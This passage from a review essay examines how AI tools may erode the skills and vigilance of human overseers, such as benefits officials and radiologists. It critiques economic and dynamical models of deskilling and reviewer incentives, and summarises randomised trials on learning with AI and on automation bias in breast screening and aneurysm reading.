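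Gan and Gan cite studies of colonoscopy and aviation in which people performed worse unaided after automation became routine, but acknowledge that none of the studies isolates the process they model. The model also leaves out automation bias and lost situation awareness, so staff who had not been following the work when the checker failed could do worse than in the simulations.

### The reserve an outage requires

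An office that plans to retrain people when the checker fails still needs enough skill to last until the training helps. Suppose it needs one unit of skill throughout an outage, that it loses 10% of its skill each period, and that new training starts to help only four periods after the outage begins. If the office starts with exactly 1 unit, it will have 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, all below the requirement. To have 1 unit left in the fourth period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

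In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to raise skill, the office must start with the required skill divided by q to the power L − 1. At the simulation's 15% loss rate and with the same delay, it would need to start with 1.63 units. The office can start with less if training already under way will finish in time, if working without the checker restores skill quickly, or if it can borrow qualified people.

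A detection floor determines how much skill the office needs. Detecting 90% of errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, requires a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.926. Squaring this and subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people contribute leaves 8.31 units of trained skill, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker has. A 99% floor would require 15.5 units.

A floor of 50% costs much less. Gan and Gan calculate its cost for organisations that all start with 2.5 units of skill. Without a floor, the combined cost of errors and upkeep is 1.835 per period with the weakest checker, 1.203 with the middle one and 0.701 with the best. The floor adds nothing for the first two organisations, which would keep enough skill anyway. It adds 0.106, about 15%, for the organisation with the best checker. The total of 0.807 is still a third lower than the middle organisation's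 cost, so in this simulation the office can buy the better checker, keep the floor and still reduce its costs.

The result depends on the assumed costs of practice and training, and an office that bears little of the harm would resist the floor. For an office bearing 30% of the harm, the same floor adds 0.030, 0.117 and 0.190 to its costs per period with the three checkers. The floor costs such an office more when its checker is better, and the office gains less from it, which is a reason for someone outside the office to impose the floor.

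An office can also meet a minimum detection rate during an outage by accepting more false alarms. If staff with the best checker let their false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, they detect 50.6% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 21.5%, with no additional skill. They then have to investigate or delay many more sound claims, which may be tolerable for a week as long as the office keeps paying the families affected.

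### The cost of keeping reviewers vigilant

The skill that an office pays to maintain is useful only if people make the effort to use it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school (2025) studied how much an organisation has to pay its reviewers to make that effort. When an AI tool rarely fails, reviewers check work that is almost always correct, so the organisation has to pay them more to stay vigilant as the tool improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

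Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). In their model, the program gets a share p of cases wrong, and the reviewer decides how much effort to put into checking. The employer cannot observe her effort and pays her according to whether the final decisions are correct. Checking changes nothing when the program is right, so effort can raise her pay only in the share p of cases it gets wrong.

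In their simplest set-up, the official's effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of the program's errors that she catches. Effort costs her half its square, counted here in pounds per claim, so catching half of the errors costs her 12.5 pence a claim. If the office pays a bonus for every correct decision, she will choose an effort equal to the bonus times p, the probability that the program is wrong. To get her to catch half of the errors, the office must pay £5 a claim when the program is wrong 10% of the time, £50 when it is wrong 1% of the time and £500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. It pays this on nearly every claim, because nearly every decision would have been correct without her.

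In this example the cost grows in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues show that it grows at least that fast under any bonus that rises linearly with the number of correct decisions, if the reviewer is risk-neutral. They also show that the cost rises without limit as p approaches zero under any payment rule based only on accuracy, but the minimum they prove for this wider class of rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. As the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and its logarithm only threefold. A better-designed bonus might therefore cost far less than the linear one, although the proof does not establish this.

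The model leaves out professional pride, concern for claimants and fear of dismissal, and it does not allow fines. Real officials check partly for such reasons. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article on Bastani and Cachon's research, maintains that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Because the model omits these norms, experiments are needed to find out how far they can sustain attention.

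In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, an organisation that finds vigilance too expensive can delay adopting the better tool, let the tool work alone and accept occasional failures, or deliberately choose a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. The last option also appears in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an earlier model in which an organisation that wants effort from its human decision-maker is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability. The Wharton article recommends tools that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

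Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. Suppose the office makes the program give a wrong answer on 5% of claims, chosen at random, and pays the official £10 each time she catches one. In the same set-up, she again chooses to catch half of the errors, and the bonuses average 25 pence a claim. The program's own error rate no longer matters, because her chance of earning a bonus depends on how many errors the office plants. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones. The office must also know the right answer to each planted case and keep the wrong one from taking effect.

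However, pay cannot make up for lost skill, because an official who can no longer recognise a wrong award will miss it no matter how large the bonus. Yin and colleagues rule out deskilling by assuming that a reviewer who makes the maximum effort catches every error. They also assume that the reviewer knows how often the program is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models workers who misjudge what the AI can do. Their mistaken beliefs affect how much effort they make and help determine whether a better tool improves joint results.

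### More cases at a lower error rate

A faster tool may bring the official more cases, so harmful decisions can multiply even if she stays as skilled and attentive as before. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the number of undetected errors in a period as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of cases, p is the share that contain an error, and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect.

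If an office handles three times as many cases with half the error rate and reviewers detect the same share of errors, it approves 3 × ½ = 1.5 times as many harmful decisions. For example, a program might process 1,000 claims a month and get 4% of them wrong, which makes 40 errors. An official who misses 30% of them lets 12 through. A better version of the program gets only 2% wrong but processes 3,000 claims, so it makes 60 errors, and she lets 18 through.

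This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that she checks 3,000 claims as thoroughly as 1,000. If her hours stay the same, she has a third of the time for each claim. If she missed 60% of errors as a result, she would let 36 through, three times the original number. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average.

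Whether 18 harmful approvals are worse than 12 depends on how much good the office does with the other claims. The rate of harmful approvals has fallen from 12 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, and if the additional 2,000 claims came from families who would otherwise have waited, the office has also done much more good. Naito argues that where errors cause severe or irreversible harm, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. This argument is more plausible for a danger that accumulates, such as insecure code in a shared system, than for benefit claims, each of which helps somebody if the office decides it correctly.

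Hiring may not keep up with the extra work. Naito assumes that the workload (the number of cases multiplied by the time each needs) grows by a constant percentage a year, while review capacity grows by a constant amount. The workload must then eventually exceed capacity. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity once delays that point by only 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the workload delays it by 11.4. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the workload exceeds capacity. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review, using a score based on countable features such as an application's length.

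These figures assume steady percentage growth and are not a forecast. The argument is meant for fields where anyone can easily submit work, such as patents, court filings and peer review. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes hospitals where a fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload. The engineer's company can likewise limit how many agents it runs, if it is willing to give up some of the speed it bought them for.

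### The work that trains future experts

In Gan and Gan's model, organisations can train people whenever they choose to pay for it. Training on demand is harder for tacit knowledge, which newcomers pick up by working beside experienced staff. Fan cites three groups of economists, including Garicano and Rayo (2025), who have modelled what happens when automating entry-level tasks removes this way of learning.

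*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn tacit knowledge from the experts they work with. Only the most knowledgeable experts run production, and each works with several novices, so the best methods spread from one generation to the next and the economy grows. Better automation of entry-level work raises output as soon as firms adopt it. But it can also move novices away from the most productive experts, and growth and welfare may then fall even if the number of junior jobs does not.

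An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the best caseworker in a benefits office can recognise 90% of wrongful refusals and an ordinary one 60%, and that trainees end up about as good as the person who taught them. If eight of ten trainees work with the best caseworker and two with ordinary colleagues, the ten will recognise 84% on average. If a new program prepares her files, she may need only four trainees, and the other six will go to ordinary colleagues. The average will then fall to 72%, even though the office still has ten trainees and decides more claims than before.

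Managers have little reason to prevent this, because the loss appears years later and perhaps at another employer. A contract cannot easily fix it either. In Ide's model, nobody can verify how much tacit knowledge an expert has passed on, so a trainee who pays for it cannot be sure of getting it.

Ide finds that technology can also strengthen the spread of knowledge if it lets more novices learn from the best experts. A program that freed the best caseworker from paperwork and gave her time for ten trainees would do this. The pessimistic result therefore depends on who works with whom after the tool arrives, and on whether practical knowledge can spread only through shared work. It would be weaker for a skill that people can learn from simulated cases with known answers. Ide models growth and welfare across an economy, so applying the model to overseers also requires assuming that they learn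 to recognise errors in the same way workers learn to produce.

### A model with a tipping point

The processes described so far are mostly gradual, but Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that people's capability can collapse once AI passes a threshold, which they put at about 85% of human expert performance. As a remedy, they propose requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI.

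Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. H is people's capability, where 1 is full competence, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which comes only from the share of tasks people still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they have almost no skill to build on and when they are close to full competence. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

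Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others are delegating. The parameters γ and δ set the strength of these two effects, respectively. Delegating reduces skill, which widens the gap between the person and the AI and encourages more delegation.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation and the AI failing in 5% of steps. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90, and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because capability fell most steeply around that value.

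#### Where the threshold comes from

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, one in which people keep full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they delegate everything and have no capability left. People may end up in either, depending on where they start. The first outcome stops being stable only when K reaches 1, so the equations by themselves have no tipping point at 0.85.

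The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. Park and colleagues report that when people begin at 0.95 and delegate 2%, capability stays near 1 for every K below 1 in the equations without random variation. They attribute the earlier collapse in the simulation to random fluctuations that push people past the point from which they would recover. The 0.85 threshold therefore reflects the chosen starting point and the amount of randomness as well as the AI's capability. Changing the other settings moved the threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

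Park and colleagues also use scope, the range of tasks a tool can do, to explain why calculators did no comparable damage. They set scope at 0.7 for current AI and 0.01 for calculators. But scope appears in neither of the two equations, so a reader cannot derive from them how it lowers the threshold.

K is also hard to measure. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on professional and academic tests by a human expert's score and cap the result at 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and later models scored between 0.94 and 0.96. But the decline in the model is driven by how much of her job a benefits official would hand over to AI, and an exam score is a poor guide to that.

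#### Whether the loss is irreversible

Park and colleagues describe the loss of capability as practically irreversible and predict that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their learning equation does not support this. They say that people who start with no capability and stop using AI altogether would need about 2,000 steps to regain half of full competence. Solving the equation with their own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and D = 0) gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. A separate analysis in the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε.

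Recovery is still slower than loss. With β at 0.03, people who delegate everything lose half their capability in 23 steps. In the model, they recover none of it while they keep delegating everything, so the trap is real if nobody can or will stop using the tool. The paper's evidence does not establish how long a step is, and it could be a week in one occupation and a month in another.

#### What the model cannot test

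In this model, a person either does each task alone, which builds her skill, or delegates it, which erodes her skill. AI assistance therefore cannot teach anyone anything, and the model excludes cases such as an official who learns from a program's warnings or maintains her skill by checking its recommendations. The model cannot help decide whether AI assistance weakens people, because it assumes that delegation does.

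To compare the model with data, Park and colleagues first set its forgetting rate to match one reported decline in each of four areas: schoolwork, colonoscopy, satellite navigation and flying. They acknowledge that the model was bound to fit each decline, because it had an adjustable rate and only one observation to match. They then fitted the capability equation to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit was close, but many things changed in schools over those years, and the data contain no sudden collapse. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

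#### The 20% practice rule

With K at 0.90 and no required practice, simulated capability fell from about 0.8 to 0.159. When people had to do 20% of tasks without AI, it ended at 0.305. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still lost well over half of what they started with. The paper treats 0.5 as the level needed for resilience, and of the practice requirements it tested, only the 40% requirement reached that level, at 0.528.

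Practice helps in every version of the model because it is the main way anyone in the model can learn, but how much it helps depends heavily on the settings. Park and colleagues tested something similar by making the AI unavailable in 20% of steps and trying different forgetting rates and scopes. Compared with a perfectly reliable AI, this made final capability 1.2 times as high under the mildest settings and 11 times as high under the harshest. An organisation that wanted to set a practice requirement would first have to measure how quickly its own staff forget, rather than adopt the model's 20%.

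## Experiments that give people an AI tool and then take it away

The tipping-point model assumes that people learn nothing from a task they hand to an AI. Researchers can test that assumption by randomly assigning people to work with or without an AI tool, then taking the tool away and giving everyone the same test.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference in their unaided scores should be due to the tool. The control group, which works without the tool, usually practises or studies too. If the AI group then scores lower, its members may have lost an ability or learned less than they would have by working alone. Most participants in these trials were learners, so the results bear more on failure to form a skill than on deskilling.

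### Practice with answers on demand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Some pupils practised as usual, some had a GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a version of it that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the answer. Nearly 1,000 pupils from about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

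KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group, but scored 17% lower on a later test of the same topic, which they took without the chatbot. Both percentages are relative, so if the control group had averaged 60 marks on the test, these pupils would have averaged about 50. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems correctly than the control group and did about as well on the test.

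The group with by far the best practice results had learned no more than pupils who practised on their own. Fan adds that the hint-giving version may have prevented the loss, but that not detecting a deficit does not prove there was none. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, reports that pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, so they could not be relied on to notice the problem themselves.

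Losses can also appear after much less exposure. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, in sessions of about 15 minutes. In Experiment 1, 354 people attempted 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Participants knew that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but it disappeared without warning before the last three. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

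The AI group did better than the control group while it had the AI and worse afterwards. The table gives the results from all three experiments for the final three problems, which everyone did unaided.

| | People analysed | Correct, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
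| Experiment 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 17-point gap in Experiment 1 may be inflated. They analysed only people who passed an attention check and solved at least three of the first 12 problems. People who could not do fractions could still reach three by copying the AI's answers if they were in the AI group. The two requirements removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably lost many of its weakest members. This could account for the whole gap in the extreme case where everyone removed would have scored zero on the final problems, since the averages for all the people originally assigned would then have been about 54% without AI and 55% with it.

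Experiment 2 corrected this with 667 new participants. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and Liu and colleagues kept only the participants who solved at least one, which removed similar shares of both groups. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions it had already seen, and removed it when the other group lost the AI, so that both groups saw their screens change. The gap was now 6 points. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, it was 7 points, with 78% for the AI group and 85% for the control group. For fractions, the better estimate of the loss is therefore about a third of the original figure.

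In Experiment 3, 201 people read pairs of short texts that took positions on a topic and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. This task is closer to an overseer's work than arithmetic is, because it involves judging whether evidence supports a claim. The gap was 13 points, but the pretest had only one question, so it was a weak check that the groups were equally able.

Skipped problems counted as wrong answers. In each experiment, the AI group's extra skips equal about half of its shortfall in correct answers, so the group may have scored lower partly because it was less willing to try. The size of this effect is impossible to determine because many people who skipped a problem would have got it wrong anyway. In Experiment 2, the difference in skips was also small enough that it could be due to chance. If the effect is real, it also matters for overseers, because their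 work depends on persistence.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that unaided work feels harder. People who never struggle through a problem may also fail to discover what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation, and participants might instead have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. They did the final problems immediately and had no money at stake, so they might have recovered by the next morning.

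### Programming, coursework and puzzles

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial closer to the engineer's job. Software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library, a package of ready-made code, with or without AI help, and then took a quiz on it. Fan reports that the AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the programming work significantly faster. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, write that the group was weaker in conceptual understanding, reading code and debugging. An engineer would need these skills to find a fault in an agent's code. The trial's sample was small, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

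The loss can outlast the session. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, André Barcaui (2025) gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. Those who had used the chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower, according to Fan. Irritation at losing the tool can hardly explain a gap that remains after six weeks.

Other trials found little or no effect on unaided ability. Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) had 117 people write essays. ChatGPT improved the essays but had no detectable effect on how much people learned or how well they applied that knowledge to new problems. A different Fan wrote the review that describes this work.

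Wu and colleagues used logic puzzles, which need no special training. The 124 people in their analysis had to put six objects in order using five clues. They did a short round alone, then 20 minutes with or without help, then another short round alone. The help was a simulated AI, in effect a button that revealed the correct place of one object chosen at random. People earned one point for each solved puzzle, and those with the button lost 0.1 or 0.18 points per press, depending on their group.

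Between the opening and final rounds, unaided speed rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute for people who never had the button, 1.66 for those who had the expensive one and 1.32 for those who had the cheap one. Results would fall in this order if easy help reduces learning, but even if help had no effect, a difference as large as the one between no help and cheap help, in the same direction, would turn up almost one time in ten. In the final round, people who had the cheap button took longer over each puzzle than people who had no button, at 112 seconds against 92, but were about as accurate.

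Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's speed in the final round from their speed in the middle one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute for people who had pressed the button, and too low by 0.15 for everyone else.

### Trials that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students with AI learned more. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The topics were blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing method CRISPR. About half of the students could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. The rest could search the web and read, but not use AI. Staff watched both groups.

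Everyone then answered five questions without any aids. The control group got 56.3% right, and AI access raised this by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class to above roughly 61% of it. A week later, without warning, the students took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again unaided. The AI group was still ahead on the test by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. Its unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the essays written while AI was available.

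The results from the second week are less certain than the immediate ones. If AI access had no effect, chance would still produce differences as large as these about seven or eight times in 100. Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. The gain falls to 0.24 standard deviations without the students whom staff saw breaking the rules, and to 0.15 without those who admitted it. Nobody was seen breaking the rules in the second week or admitted to it, so cheating is unlikely to explain the gain that remained.

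Some of the AI group's advantage may come from how it spent its time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes suggest that the AI also worked as a tutor, since students most often asked it to explain a concept.

A trial with law students had a similar result. It tested whether students who used AI to pull together legal materials would later struggle to apply the rules without it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, those students did better, because the tool had helped them understand the rules. Much of the benefits official's job is also applying rules to new cases. The University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, an article on what appears to be the same trial, cautions that the tasks were more structured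 than many real legal assignments and that the effects of relying on AI for a long time are still unknown.

People may also learn a lot when they do the work and the AI comments on it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), which Fan reviews, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

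Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 14 other trials that gave people AI tools during a learning task and then tested them unaided. The average effect in those 14 trials was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Judging by this average, learning with AI does not normally lower unaided performance.

But the average is a poor forecast for an office that buys an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes note that many of the trials tested tools designed to teach, and that some compared AI with human tutoring or active classes rather than ordinary study. Fan questions the quality of the studies. One review of 56 of them found that only 21% met minimum standards for statistical power, meaning they had enough participants to detect a plausible effect. An analysis of trials in mathematics teaching found signs of substantial publication bias, which occurs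 when striking results are published more often than dull ones.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

A popular explanation for these conflicting results is that people learn when they ask an AI for an explanation but not when they ask for the answer. In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked participants in the AI group how they had mainly used the tool. These participants' scores on the final three problems differed widely.

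| Main use of the AI | People | Correct | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Getting hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the entire loss was among those who asked for answers. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split in their screen recordings. According to the summary in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who had the AI write or debug the code scored far lower.

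Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted them by who had done the work. Students who had the AI write for them handed in essays 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later, without AI, that advantage had vanished. Students who had used it only to help with their own work were still ahead on the test by 0.24 standard deviations. However, only 9% of the AI users, about half a dozen people, were in the group that had the AI do the writing. The highest scores on the immediate test also came from students who used it in both ways, which does not fit a simple rule that having the AI do some of the work prevents learning.

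A bigger problem is that people in these comparisons chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more able or more interested, in which case they would have done better with any tool or none. In the table, the 37 people who had the AI but did not use it practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they got 89% of the final problems right, against 77% for the control group. Since the AI cannot have taught them anything, they must have been more capable or more determined to begin with. This did not show up in the three easy problems at the start, where scores did not differ significantly between the groups. A similar hidden difference could explain the better scores of people who asked for hints.

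In the logic puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they pressed the button improved more, while how often they pressed it made no difference. They describe this as an association because they did not assign anyone to think for longer, so it is also unclear here whether the extra thinking caused the improvement.

Random assignment can deal with part of the problem. Contractor and Reyes identify six trials that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of them, learners steered away from copying had higher unaided scores. Bastani and colleagues' hints raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot. In other trials, the gains were 0.22 from written guidance on using AI (Gallegos), 0.13 to 0.14 from required note-taking (Kreijkes and colleagues), and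 0.78 from a structured sequence of prompts (Hou and colleagues).

The other two trials found no such benefit. Bassner and colleagues found no detectable difference in knowledge gains between students who used a tutor built to support learning and students who used ordinary ChatGPT. In a trial by Franco and colleagues, written guidance changed how students used the AI, and they pasted fewer questions into it. Their exam scores did not improve, which counts against the popular explanation.

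Fan also points out that researchers can randomly assign a tool's design, but not the thinking people do while using it. One person may read hints passively, while another checks every line of a complete answer. The steering trials show that a tool's design can affect learning, but it is only plausible that the cause is how much of the thinking people do themselves.

The trials with opposite results also differed in their incentives and in what participants had to learn. Contractor and Reyes told the Middlebury students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct test answers with tickets in a cash lottery, while Liu and colleagues paid everyone the same. The Middlebury students were learning facts and concepts, which a clear explanation can teach. Liu and colleagues tested fractions, which people mostly get better at through practice.

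The effect of AI on learning may also depend on whether students use it to save time. The students at Middlebury had little to gain by finishing early, but Contractor and Reyes warn that many students elsewhere are likely to use AI to save time. They cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), in which the loss in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on their homework as pupils without AI got the same scores as those pupils.

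These trials do not show how much each difference contributed, because the researchers did not vary them one at a time. If the benefits official's office counts the files she closes, she has a reason to accept the program's answer and move on, and no reward for understanding the case. That makes her situation more like that of Liu and colleagues' participants than that of the students who could win money by learning.

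### From learners to experienced overseers

In most of these trials, people used the tool for a very short time compared with a working life. An effect that appears within fifteen minutes could grow over years of daily use, or it could fade as people learn when to rely on the tool. Liu and colleagues say their experiments cannot determine which will happen.

These trials also provide little evidence about verification. They mostly scored people's own answers, not their ability to recognise wrong ones. Liu and colleagues gave their AI the correct solutions beforehand, and Wu and colleagues made their simulated assistant right every time. Participants in those two trials therefore had no AI mistakes to practise catching, whereas an overseer might get that practice from a tool that sometimes fails.

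One trial followed experienced professionals for three months. Autor et al. (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a plan to give some practising patent lawyers a specialised AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims, the sentences that define what an invention covers. Yao reports that the lawyers drafted better with the tool, and that senior lawyers who had used it also did better than the control group in a later task without it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in that task. More of them than in the control group did well, but more also did badly, which suggests that some learned from the tool while others used it to avoid the work they would have learned from.

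The Signal, a newsletter, reports that the study included 133 lawyers from 11 American firms. It gives the advantage in unaided work as 0.32 standard deviations overall and 0.45 for the senior lawyers. It also says the researchers think people may need a foundation of expertise before AI help gives them lasting ability. If that is also true of programming, the engineer who learned to program before she had an agent is more likely to gain lasting ability from it than the colleague who joined last year.

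The result is good evidence that regular AI use need not weaken an expert's skills within months, but it is weaker evidence about overseers. The lawyers still did skilled work themselves with the tool's help, whereas an official who approves a program's decisions may do very little of the work herself. The scores measure the quality of the lawyers' work, not how many of an AI system's errors they would have caught. Three months is also a short time for an established skill to fade, and none of these trials followed experienced overseers for longer.

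## Experiments in which the AI is present and sometimes wrong

In some experiments, researchers leave the AI in place, make some of its advice wrong and record whether people notice. These experiments measure whether people use the ability they have, while trials that take a tool away measure what people can do alone.

A wrong approval by the benefits official could come from automation bias or from lost skill. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it also measures how well people perform without advice, which some of the best-known experiments don't do.

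Someone who relies on a tool that is usually right may make fewer mistakes overall than someone who works alone, even if they make more mistakes when the tool is wrong.

### Gains in cancer screening

The largest trial was in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

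With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI support and 765 with double reading. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI support non-inferior if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The result does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

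Screening with AI support caught 338 of the roughly 420 cancers eventually found in that group (80.5%), while double reading caught 262 of about 355 (73.8%). The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Some of the 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

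The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the AI's output. They saw the risk score from the start, but turned on the marks that highlighted suspicious areas only at the end of each reading, after looking for themselves. The AI labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9%. Most of the roughly 400 dismissals must have been right, at least for the next two years, because only about 82 women in the whole AI group had an interval cancer.

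Because MASAI compared two whole procedures, it cannot show how often the AI alerted a radiologist to a cancer she had overlooked, or how often a low score led her to miss one she would otherwise have found. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, so newcomers might do worse.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, cites two non-randomised studies in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%. Sánchez reviews similar evidence from bowel examinations. In one trial of 685 patients, a detection aid raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

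MASAI used an older version of its AI, and a newer one may not help equally with every cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an update raised the share of screen-detected cancers given the top risk score from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which the human readers had not caught, the share stayed at about 45%.

### When the advice is wrong

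To measure the effect of bad advice, researchers have to control when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to earn the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

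*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment with scans for cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine readers assessed 20 cases both with and without AI. Alongside the mammography results, the table shows how they rated the scans on which the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Same scans: false AI flag |
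|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

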